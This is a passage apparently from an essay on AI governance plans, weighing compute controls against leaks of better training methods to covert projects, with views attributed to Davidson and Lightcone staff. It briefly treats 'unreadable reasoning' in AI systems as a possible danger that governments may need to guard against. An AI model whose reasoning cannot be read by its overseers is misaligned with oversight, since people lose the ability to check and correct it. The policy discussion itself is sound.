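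Unlike data centers, better methods can also leak to covert projects. Davidson suggests favoring methods that work only with a lot of compute, and designing legal projects' software to run badly on anyone else's chips. These measures might slow the leaks, but a covert project with good engineers would have years to adapt the software.

A staff member at Lightcone, an organization that worked on the scenario, also favors controlling compute rather than trying to stop methods from improving, and guesses that in many cases this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. A Plan A author replied that this was one of about five plans competitive with the scenario's version. The estimate of 15 to 30 years seems optimistic if methods keep improving at past rates, since a threefold yearly gain would multiply what each chip can do by more than 14 million over 15 years.

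Davidson leans towards starting this way mainly because governments could change course later. If unreadable reasoning turned out to be too dangerous, they could build more data centers, though this would take time. If they started with Plan A and then found they couldn't detect cheating quickly, they would have to persuade companies and voters to destroy chips and factories worth trillions of dollars. A temporary halt on both chips and methods would preserve even more options, but governments would have to do without better AI while they found out whether their inspections worked.
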